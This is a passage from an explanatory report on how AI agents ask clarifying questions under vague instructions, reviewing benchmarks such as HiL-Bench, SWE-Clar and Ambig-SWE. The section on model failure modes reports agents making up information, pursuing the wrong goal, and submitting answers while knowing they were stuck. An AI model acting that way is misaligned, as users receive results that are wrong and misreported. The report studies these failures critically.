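Models did much worse when the missing detail was smaller. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) created 419 tasks by only deleting text from programming-contest problems, leaving one to three gaps in each. In each turn, a model either asked one question or submitted its code. If GPT-4o judged that the question matched a deleted detail, the model received the answer. Filling every gap required about 1.65 questions per task on average.

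| Model | Questions asked per task | Question score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The question score is higher when a model asks the right questions early. A correct question earns 1 point in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third, and the total is divided by the most the model could have earned in the turns it used. This inflates the scores of models that stop early, because a model that asks one correct question and then writes code gets full marks even if two other details are missing. The scores are still low. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than the tasks required, but many of them weren't about the missing details.

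Fang and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering does little to improve clarification, but the evidence is thin because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the only model they ran both with and without reasoning. They also report a sharp decline when a task has several gaps. The best model found the gap in 30% of tasks with one gap, while the best rate for finding both gaps in tasks with two was 8%. But a model with an independent 30% chance of finding each gap would find both 9% of the time, so the decline doesn't show that each gap is harder to find when a task has several.

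Some of the deleted details were not needed either. In one published example, a problem starts with a stack of 100 cards and allows at most 100 operations, each adding or removing one card. The annotators deleted a sentence saying the stack always has at least one card, but a reader can work that out from the numbers. In another, they deleted a worked example, but the text still asked for the "shortest palindrome". The models' code was wrong in both cases, but asking a question would have been unnecessary. If many tasks are like this, the low scores are partly due to models correctly not asking.

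Claude Sonnet 4.5's first replies covered 85% of the key points in *ClarEval*, but it asked only 0.29 questions per task in *ClarifyCodeBench*. The two tests use different instructions, but their missing details also differ in how easy they are to notice. "Process this list" is obviously incomplete, while a contest problem that lacks one sentence still looks finished.

### Which gaps agents overlook

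Fang and colleagues sorted the missing details in their test into ten types, including undefined terms, output format, edge cases, units and rounding. Three of the five models they ran without reasoning asked about every gap in numerical precision and two-thirds of the gaps in units. None asked about more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie, or more than 16.7% of the gaps in how a collection of items behaves. Some of these types are rare in the test, so a few tasks could change the percentages a lot. The pattern is still plausible, because a number without a unit looks incomplete, while a missing tie-breaking rule matters only when two items tie.

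Models are also weak at recognizing unclear scope. In Su and Cardie's study, models' explanations of why a question was ambiguous cited scope much less often than human annotators' explanations did, and cited names shared by several people or things more often. Yet 45% of the researchers' incomplete first queries in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* lacked scope.

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues tested how often newer agents ask about different kinds of gaps in their instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent asked for clarification at least once, averaged over five models and four scaffolds.

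| Subject of the gap | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraint | 5.8% | 4.9% |

An agent that hasn't been given a goal has an obvious reason to ask, because it doesn't know what to produce. When only a constraint is missing, the task still looks complete. For example, nothing in "remove the old logs" suggests that the security records are off limits, so an agent would have to think of that possibility itself.

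How often agents ask depends heavily on the scaffold. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw scaffold, but in only 8.5–10.7% in the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, one of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). A model that rarely asks in one scaffold may therefore still be able to notice missing details.

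## Whether agents notice gaps that appear during the work

Some gaps appear only after an agent has started work. On the log server, the agent might open a configuration file to check how old a log must be before it is removed and see a limit of 30 days, then find a second file with a limit of 90 days. An agent that looks for missing details only when it first reads the instruction to remove the old logs would miss this conflict.

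*HiL-Bench*, the Scale AI test set of 300 programming and database tasks, contains many gaps of this kind. Trinh and colleagues designed it to measure selective escalation, their term for an agent's ability to recognize during a task that it can't find a missing detail by searching or reasoning, and then to ask someone who knows.

### How HiL-Bench works

Half of the tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real problem reports from large software projects. The other half come from BIRD, in which an agent writes a database query to answer a plain-English question. Trinh and colleagues avoided the older SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorized many of its problems.

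Domain experts then put three to five blockers into each task by editing the instruction, the code, or the database and its documentation. They stored the answers in a separate registry that the agent can't open. In the task of counting "quick pit stops", a good run would go like this:

1. The agent reads the question and looks through the tables and the business documentation for a definition of "quick".
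2. It finds none and calls a tool named ask_human to ask how many seconds count as quick.
3. The simulated user matches the question to a blocker and returns the stored answer.
4. The agent uses the answer and works on until it meets the next blocker.
5. It submits a query, which passes only if the result is correct.

An agent that picks 25 seconds on its own can still write a query that runs without an error and returns a believable count.

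Each blocker had to meet seven criteria. To prevent guessing, it had to have too many possible answers, which ruled out common defaults such as three retries or port 8080. To prevent searching, the answer could not appear anywhere the agent could look, so for coding tasks the researchers also removed the project's edit history. The blocker also had to prevent a correct result until the agent resolved it, have one exact answer, reveal nothing about the other blockers, be realistic, and fit the task it appeared in.

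Contradictions are easier to guess than missing numbers. One coding task, for example, requires showing only the strongest confidence rating for each security vulnerability, but also keeping every rating that applies. An agent that picked one requirement at random might be right half the time, but in a task with four such blockers, it would get all four right only about 6% of the time. The 5% limit on runs solved without the question tool also removed tasks that the reference models could solve by guessing.

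The simulated user is stricter than most people would be. It rejects questions that are too broad and resolves at most one blocker per question, so an agent that combines three questions in one message gets one answer. In a check against human labels, it recognized 91% of the valid questions. At that rate, an agent that asked one good question about each of four blockers would have at least one rejected in about 31% of tasks, although it could rephrase and try again.

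Trinh and colleagues also tested whether agents need to explore before they can find the gaps. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the question tool, but no way to inspect the database or its documentation. It asked about only 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could inspect them. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the question itself. Some of the other gaps are partly visible from the start, such as the word "quick" with no number attached. But the agent has a good reason not to ask for the number until it has checked that the documentation doesn't give one.

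### Scoring questions with Ask-F1

An agent could find nearly every blocker by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues score its questions in two ways. Precision is the share of its questions that hit a blocker. Recall is the share of blockers that it asked about. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent finds four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, which is 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers.

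| Behaviour in a task with five blockers | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, four blockers found | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| One question, one blocker found | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Five questions, four blockers found | 80% | 80% | 80% |

On Ask-F1, an agent that asks one good question and guesses the other four details scores more than twice as high as an agent that asks 50 questions and guesses one detail. That ranking may be right for a database report, where 50 questions would take longer than writing the query by hand, but it would be wrong for deleting production data, where four unstated assumptions could do far more damage than a tedious conversation. Unlike the value-of-information rule, Ask-F1 doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

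Every task in the set also contains blockers, so an agent always has something it should ask about. Needless questions lower an agent's precision, but the test can't measure whether the agent would refrain from asking when the instructions are complete.

### Results for the models of early 2026

The first models that Trinh and colleagues tested did well with full information and badly when they had to decide whether to ask. All of them ran in the SWE-agent scaffold. The table gives pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs.

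| Model | Database, full information | Database, can ask | Coding, full information | Coding, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. When Scale AI announced the test in April 2026, *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reported best scores with the question tool of 38% on database tasks and 12% on coding tasks.

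The models solved almost nothing without the question tool, so their score with questions divided by their score with full information is roughly the share of the score lost to missing information that they recovered by asking. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered about 43% on database tasks and 14% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 recovered about 20% on database tasks and 2% on coding tasks.

Part of the drop comes from the rule that an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers in database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it would find all four in about 14% of runs, and in at least one of three runs on 36% of tasks. Its actual score was 39%. A model can ask about most of the missing details and still fail most of the tasks. The rule is realistic for work in which one wrong value ruins the result, but the pass rate understates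 how well the models noticed gaps.

The scores for their questions show this more directly:

| Tasks | Model | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 54% | 61% | 57.5% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 36% | 59% | 44.5% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 54% | 23% | 32.1% |
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 55% | 14% | 22.3% |
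| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 | 48% | 36% | 41.1% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 1.8 | 52% | 27% | 35.6% |
| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.5 | 57% | 24% | 33.2% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 26% | 35% | 29.9% |

GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, but the average task had four blockers. Since one question can resolve at most one blocker, the model had almost no chance of passing.

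No model asked about more than 36% of the blockers in coding tasks, even though these tasks had slightly fewer blockers than the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many common programming habits that they can always make a plausible guess. A business term like "quick pit stop" has no standard definition, so it is easier to notice when the definition is missing.

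### How each model family failed

Trinh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 sort more than 3,600 failed runs by what went wrong, and concluded that each company's models fail in a characteristic way.

OpenAI's GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing a gap. In one database task, the documentation stated that the economic_resilience column did not exist in the production database. GPT-5.4 used it anyway to represent "stable economic conditions". In another task, it had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. The GPT models asked so rarely that giving them the question tool hardly changed how they failed.

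Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more questions on database tasks, but many were too broad to get an answer. The tool did make it more likely to act. Without the tool, Gemini never took the decisive step, such as running a query, in 56% of the runs where it failed at using its tools. With it, that share fell to 18%, and in the rest it took a wrong step. These percentages come from only 50 and 17 failed runs, respectively.

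Claude Opus 4.6 often explored at length without acting, and sometimes recognized that it was stuck. Elfeki and colleagues stress that in 45% of its "alignment failures", meaning runs in which it pursued the wrong goal or made up information, Claude knew it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This is weak evidence that Claude notices gaps but won't ask, because the 45% is 9 of 20 runs, all from the condition without the question tool, in which Claude had nobody to ask. With the tool, the share was 40% for Claude, 35% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29% for GPT-5.4, again from small numbers of runs. Claude did differ from the others in being the only model to call a task impossible in its written reasoning.

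Trinh and colleagues argue that these patterns come from the models rather than the tasks, because they recur in both domains. The coding results only partly support this. Claude asked about as many questions on coding tasks as on database tasks, but its precision fell from 54% to 26%, the lowest of the four models. On coding tasks, all the models often submitted work despite clear signs that it was wrong, and the researchers found no case of any model, including Claude, calling a task impossible. A developer choosing between models would learn more from each model's precision and recall on similar work than from a general description of its family.

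### The leaderboard in December 2026

By 5 December 2026, the best models solved about twice as many HiL-Bench tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares some leaderboard scores with those in the paper from the spring. Both sets of scores combine coding and database tasks.

| Model | Paper, spring 2026 | Leaderboard, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | – | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 77.3% |
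| Grok 4.7 | – | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 4.3% |

The leaderboard scores are almost certainly pass@3, not Ask-F1. GPT-5.3-Codex's leaderboard score of 4.3% matches its pass@3 of 4% in the paper, where its Ask-F1 was 28%. Most of the scores also correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300, such as Muse Wonder's 79.67% (239 tasks).

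The text accompanying the leaderboard still describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with a score of 24%, but the ranking now gives it 38%. Trinh and colleagues do not explain the difference. Four of the older models gained between 11 and 15 points, while the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex barely changed, which suggests that Scale AI ran at least some models again. It may also have changed the test conditions. In the paper, the four models that gained had asked about roughly half of the blockers, and the other two had asked about a quarter or less. A larger limit on steps or a more lenient simulated user would help models that ask often much more than those that seldom ask.

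For this reason, the fairest measure of progress is the difference between scores on the December leaderboard. Claude models went from 38% with Opus 4.6 to 77% with Fable 5.2, a smaller gain than the one from 24%. Much of the improvement at the top came between October and December. In October, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7% and every other model below 67%. By December, three more models had reached at least 74%. Each score has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance.

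Better programming explains some of this rise, but probably not most of it. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 80% of the tasks, averaged across the two domains. If a newer model found the same blockers but solved every task once it had the answers, it would score about 48%, well short of 77%. Models that program well can also still do poorly on HiL-Bench. Scale Labs report that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon solve about 99% of tasks on a newer version of SWE-Bench Pro, yet they score 57% and 62% on HiL-Bench. The leading models must therefore be getting more of the missing details, either by asking or by guessing better than the models that Trinh and colleagues used to screen the tasks.

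Guessing could have become easier because 200 of the 300 tasks are public, so a model trained after their release may have seen some of them. Separate scores for the 100 private tasks would help show whether that matters. Companies may also have trained their models for this skill, which Trinh and colleagues showed can be taught through reinforcement learning on such tasks. If the skill carries over to other work, that would be a real improvement and not a flaw in the test.

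The larger uncertainty is whether the same models would ask without encouragement. Trinh and colleagues tell every agent in the system prompt that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve from its environment. The rise shows that the best models can now find and resolve most such gaps when told to ask, but not what they do when a user gives them a task and leaves. In *Ambig-SWE*, older models almost never asked unless the prompt mentioned asking, and *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that the models of spring 2026 also seldom asked in commercial scaffolds with their default prompts.

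Pass@3 also does not penalize needless questions. A model could reach 80% by asking 20 questions per task, which few users would tolerate, so the leaders' Ask-F1 scores matter as much as their pass rates. If the three runs are independent, a model with a pass@3 of 77% could succeed on as few as 39% of single runs.

### Questions in real use

Claude Code asks for clarification more often as tasks become more complex. Anthropic analysed 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but interruptions rose more slowly than questions.

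Only some of these stops concerned vague instructions. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for a large sample of stops and interruptions, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add technical details or correct a mistake | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
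| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The 13% is the closest match to clarifying questions about underspecified instructions, but it is probably too low, because asking the user to choose between approaches can also settle what they want. For example, Claude might ask whether to delete the old logs or archive them. However, the choice may also be a technical one that the user would rather leave to the agent.

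People's reasons for interrupting suggest that Claude also missed chances to ask. In almost a third of interruptions, people supplied context or corrected a mistake. Claude had probably filled a gap with an assumption in some of these cases, but others were ordinary technical errors that no question would have prevented.

Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. This concern is reasonable, since on HiL-Bench only about a quarter of the questions Claude Opus 4.6 asked during coding tasks addressed an actual blocker. Product features may also affect the numbers. Claude Code, for instance, has a planning mode in which the agent discusses its approach with the user before changing any files.

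People also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. This works only if a wrong assumption is visible while they are looking. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. During such a long turn, an agent can encounter several gaps while its user is away.

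## How much asking improves the result, and which questions help

A question helps only if the user can answer it and the agent can use the answer to improve its work. Coding agents that ask about missing details solve far more tasks than agents that have to guess. They still solve fewer than agents given every detail at the start, partly because they stop asking too early and partly because they ask for things the user doesn't know.

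### Gains on shortened problem reports

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested six models on shortened problem reports, with and without a simulated user to question, and on the complete reports. Every model solved more tasks when it could ask questions, and still more when it had the complete report. Both differences were statistically significant for all six models.

| Model | Tasks solved when asking | Share of full-information rate | Implied full-information rate |
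|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% | 69% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 27% | 80% | 34% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 7% | 59% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% | 9% |

The last column is the first number divided by the second, so it is approximate.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that asking improved results by "up to 74%" over the setting where the agent had nobody to ask. That figure is the relative increase for the model that gained most. An agent that went from solving 23% of tasks to solving 40% would have improved by 74%, but by only 17 percentage points. Deepseek-v2 gained less than 3 percentage points.

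The gain also depends on the prompt requiring the agent to ask questions, in at most three exchanges. Qwen 3 Coder often skipped the questions and started coding, so the researchers gave it a separate first step in which it could only ask questions. A user whose agent never asks on its own would not get this gain.

Claude Sonnet 4's 89% is the least certain number in the table. An earlier version of the paper gave 61%, with the model solving about 45% of tasks when asking. The lower figure suggested that more capable models make poorer use of answers, while the higher one suggests the opposite. Neither figure is conclusive, because both count tasks that the model would have solved without answers. When it had nobody to ask, Sonnet 4 explored the code at length and tried several solutions to make up for the missing details.

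Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps from memory instead. In one task with nobody to ask, it recalled internet standards on two-digit years, assumed that the program's cut-off of 70 was wrong, and wrote a correct fix. This may reflect good programming knowledge, or the project's real fix may have been in the model's training data. Either way, asking improves the result less when the model's guess is already correct.

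The comparison with complete reports is also slightly uneven. The simulated user knew which files needed changes and could tell an agent that asked, but agents given the complete report did not receive that list.

*Ask or Assume*, a later paper, suggests that agents can nearly close the remaining gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 61.2% of underspecified SWE-bench Verified tasks as a single agent and 69.4% when a separate agent looked for missing details. The second figure is close to its rate with complete instructions.

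### Building new software for a client

An agent that fixes a bug can learn a lot from the existing code. New software offers fewer clues about what the client wants. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. In this October 2026 study, each task runs as follows:

1. The agent receives an incomplete request and a workspace with some files and data.
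2. It inspects the files and questions a simulated client that has the complete requirements. It can ask as many questions as it likes, but it can't start building.
3. When the agent ends the conversation, the researchers freeze everything it has learned and copy it into two separate runs.
4. In one run, the agent builds the software, which must pass every acceptance test.
5. In the other, it answers three to seven questions about what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund.

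The runs are separate because a test question could reveal a requirement the agent had missed. The tasks have 512 requirements in total, each with its own question and acceptance tests.

GPT-5.6 Luna played the client, and a second copy of Luna checked each reply before the agent saw it. The client's first draft reply was wrong for at least 300 of 4,418 questions (about 7%), and the review corrected most of those errors. In experiments without a reviewer, the agent may receive similar errors as facts.

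Li and colleagues ran two of the models under three conditions. The table gives the share of whole tasks passed, with the average share of individual requirements met in brackets.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No client to ask | 6% (38%) | 5% (36%) |
| Questions before coding | 49% (83%) | 39% (78%) |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% (93%) | 71% (91%) |

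Asking recovered 62% of the loss for Luna, or (49 − 6) / (75 − 6), and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The gains are large partly because one unmet requirement fails the whole task. Without a client to ask, Luna met more than a third of the requirements, but it rarely met every requirement in a project.

The 6% probably also overstates how badly guessing would work for a real client. Automatic tests depend on how the program is started and what form its inputs and outputs take, and an agent with no client has to guess any of these details that the files don't specify. A program that does the right calculation but labels a field differently can fail the tests, whereas a real client might ask for the label to be changed. Some of the agents' improvement from asking therefore came from learning the expected formats rather than from understanding the client's business better.

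Nine models completed the standard version, with questions before coding:

| Model | Tasks passed | Score on questions about requirements | Hidden requirements the client fully disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 249 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 261 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 212 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 220 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 202 |
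| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 198 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 201 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 172 |

Each pass rate has a margin of error of 9 or 10 points, so the order of the leading models could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra may also have had an advantage, because Li and colleagues used it to extract the requirements from the real conversations and to help write the tests and reference solutions. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency, but a model may still understand requirements more easily when it phrased them itself.

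Models that got more information out of the client generally passed more tasks, and the two rankings were almost the same. A strong model is likely to be good at both asking questions and writing software, so this doesn't prove that better questions caused the better software. Comparing the three conditions gives better evidence that the information itself matters, because the model stays the same.

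### What agents still don't know when they stop asking

The agents could ask any number of questions, but they ended the conversation when the client had fully disclosed only 34–54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The client had partly disclosed some of the others, which this count excludes. The simulated client was instructed to stay within the scope of each question, while a real client might volunteer related details.

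An agent doesn't need the client to state every requirement. GPT-6 Astra gave fully correct answers about 404 of the 512 requirements, although the client had spelled out only 249. It found or worked out the others from the request, the files and partial answers. Still, the two models that were also tested with the complete requirements did much better with them than when they had to ask, so they had stopped asking before they knew enough.

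Agents did not always understand a requirement, even when they had been told it in full. Depending on the model, 3–6% of answers about fully disclosed requirements were wrong, and another 2–15% left out something important. Luna had the highest share of incomplete answers.

Agents also failed to implement some requirements they understood. An agent's code met a requirement 86–91% of the time when the agent explained it correctly, but only 34–68% of the time when the explanation was wrong. In one task, Luna correctly explained that the program should reject malformed historical data but accept an empty history. Its code first converted the input into a list, which turned an invalid empty input into a valid one, so the program raised no error. In another task, Luna's explanation of a filter left out what should happen when nothing matches, but its code handled that case correctly.

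A user who asks an agent to repeat the requirements back will therefore catch some misunderstandings, but not the mistakes the agent makes while coding.

### Asking before coding or throughout

Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash on the same 100 tasks and found that letting the agents ask questions at any time made the results much worse.

| Model and measure | Questions only before coding | Questions at any time |
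|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 49% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, score on requirements | 71.8% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 39% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, score on requirements | 73.2% | 50.9% |

Luna passed 30 tasks only when it had to finish asking questions before starting work, and 7 others only when it could ask throughout. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the numbers were 29 and 3. This seems odd at first, because an agent that can ask at any time could ask everything at the start.

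Li and colleagues tentatively suggest that agents get confused when answers, old assumptions and code revisions alternate. An agent might assume that a report covers calendar months, write code for that, learn that the client wants four-week periods, and later treat its old assumption as a requirement. The lower scores on requirements fit this explanation, since these agents knew less about what the client wanted despite having more chances to find out.

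A simpler explanation fits those scores equally well. An agent that can start coding immediately may ask fewer questions, especially once it has a program that runs. A separate phase for questions makes it look for missing information before it starts coding. If so, the phase works as a reminder to ask, which stronger models may not need. Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash were by far the cheapest models in the study, at about 10 cents per task compared with $5.39 for GPT-6 Astra, so the result may not hold for the best models.

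Asking first also can't cover everything. In the real Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, and an agent that could no longer contact the client would have missed any that the client hadn't yet thought of. Some blockers in *HiL-Bench* also become visible only when an agent reads a particular file. In *SWE-Clar*, agents that asked before coding could still inspect the workspace before and between questions.

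### Exploring before asking

*Ambig-SWE* shows how looking at the code before asking questions can help. Claude Sonnet 3.5 seems to have explored the project first, even though the prompt put questions first. Its questions reflected an understanding of the code and followed no obvious pattern. Claude Haiku 3.5 typically asked three questions regardless of the task and built them from keywords in the report. Llama 3.1 70B often asked stock questions, such as whether there were any known workarounds.

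One shortened report, for example, described a method that failed on a certain kind of text input while a similar method worked. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method had the problem, and the user said it was Header.fromstring. When Llama asked about workarounds for a different bug, the user had no information to give.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how much new information the answers contained. They used a language model to convert the shortened report into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, once without the answers and once with them added. The distance between the two lists is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so answers that add nothing give a distance of 0.

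| Model | Questions per conversation | Distance | Tasks solved when asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-v2 | 4.6 | 0.142 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.136 | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.135 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.6 | 0.101 | 5% |

GPT-4o also rated how much new and detailed information the answers contained. Llama's averaged 3.58 out of 5, and those of the other three models averaged around 4.

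Deepseek-v2 obtained as much new information as the Claude models but solved far fewer tasks. It solved only about 12% even with complete reports, so its programming ability limited it more than its questions did. The distance also treats all new information alike, so an answer about the history of a bug can change it as much as an answer that identifies the faulty line.

Sonnet 3.5 is also a better programmer than the other three, so these differences don't prove that exploring first leads to better questions. *HiL-Bench* provides stronger evidence because it tested the same model with and without database access, and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about far fewer blockers when it couldn't inspect the database. On the log server, an agent can only ask what "old" means until it has read the configuration, and then it can ask whether the 30-day or the 90-day limit applies.

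### File locations and expected behaviour

Nearly every conversation in *Ambig-SWE* covered the program's expected behaviour or the nature of the error. Agents less often asked which files they needed to change, though the older models did better when they had that information.

| Model | Tasks in which it obtained file locations | Solved with locations | Solved without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | 59.5% | 37.9% |
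| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25% | 36.9% | 24.8% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 13.2% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30% | 6.3% | 4.3% |

These four models had only 30 steps per task, and a file name saved them some searching. Without file locations, Deepseek-v2 did worse than when it could not ask questions at all, apparently because it asked about other things and then ran out of steps looking for the error.

The agents chose when to ask, so the tasks in the two columns may differ in difficulty, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's large gain comes from fewer than 50 tasks. But the benefit seems to shrink as models get better at navigating code. In the earlier version of the paper, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 47% of tasks with locations and 44% without them.

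In that earlier version, Qwen 3 Coder solved about 46% of tasks when asking, against 55% in the final one, and it did worse with file locations (40%) than without them (48%). According to its logs, it got the file names from the user and then searched the code for them anyway, as if following a fixed procedure. This wasted the user's time and used up a question that could have been about the program's expected behaviour, which may not be clear from the code.

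### Which missing details matter most

"Expected behaviour" and "the nature of the error" are broad categories. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) divided missing information into six kinds and estimated how much each affects an agent's success. They derived these from 112 real problem reports that experts had marked as badly underspecified.

They ranked them by Shapley value, which divides the credit for a joint result among its contributors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. Each contributor's value is the average amount it improves the result when contributors are added one at a time, across every possible order.

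Suppose an agent has these success rates on a set of bugs:

| What the report contains | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Neither detail | 20% |
| Only the error message | 35% |
| Only the expected behaviour | 25% |
| Both | 45% |

The error message adds 15 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5 points. The expected behaviour adds 5 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 7.5. The two values add up to 25, the difference between having neither detail and having both. Averaging over the orders matters because some details are worth more in combination. With six kinds of information, there are 720 orders.

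Testing an agent on every combination would take too many runs, so the researchers estimated the values. GPT-5 rewrote SWE-bench Verified reports to remove one to three randomly chosen kinds of information. An agent built on Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, then attempted 700 of the rewritten reports without asking questions. Its success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% on the complete reports. The researchers trained three simple statistical models to predict success from the kinds of information each report contained, then calculated Shapley values for those predictions.

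| Kind of information | Example | Share of total Shapley value | How often missing in the 112 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | Error message, wrong output | 34% | 65% or 33% |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change, and how | 18% | 37% |
| Version and environment | Python version, operating system | 16% | 3% |
| Reproduction steps | Command or input that triggers the bug | 14% | 12% |
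| Expected behaviour | Correct return value | 11% | 33% or 65% |
| External references | Contents of a linked page | 7% | 15% |

Two entries in the last column are uncertain. The paper's table gives 65% for error information and 33% for expected behaviour, but its text reverses them. The paper concludes that the detail people omit most often isn't the one agents need most, but if the table is right, error information is both.

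Error messages may matter so much because they help an agent find the bug. They often include the file name and line where the program failed, which is similar to the file locations that helped older models in *Ambig-SWE*. A description of the expected behaviour specifies what a correct fix should achieve, but an agent can sometimes infer that from the code around the bug.

The ranking is uncertain because the margins of error overlap, and the researchers describe the order as only an indicative trend. They report that their statistical models predicted success with more than 80% accuracy, against 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. But the agent failed on 76% of the reports, so always predicting failure should be right 76% of the time, not 52%. The rewriting instructions also allowed GPT-5 to leave vague traces of the error and the expected behaviour where a report would otherwise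 sound unnatural, which may lower the estimates for both.

The ranking is also specific to bug reports and to one model. A request for new software has no error message to ask for, and in *SWE-Clar* agents mostly needed to learn the expected behaviour. On the log server, the most valuable missing detail is a constraint, such as the instruction to keep the security records, which none of the six kinds quite covers.

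### Questions that users can answer

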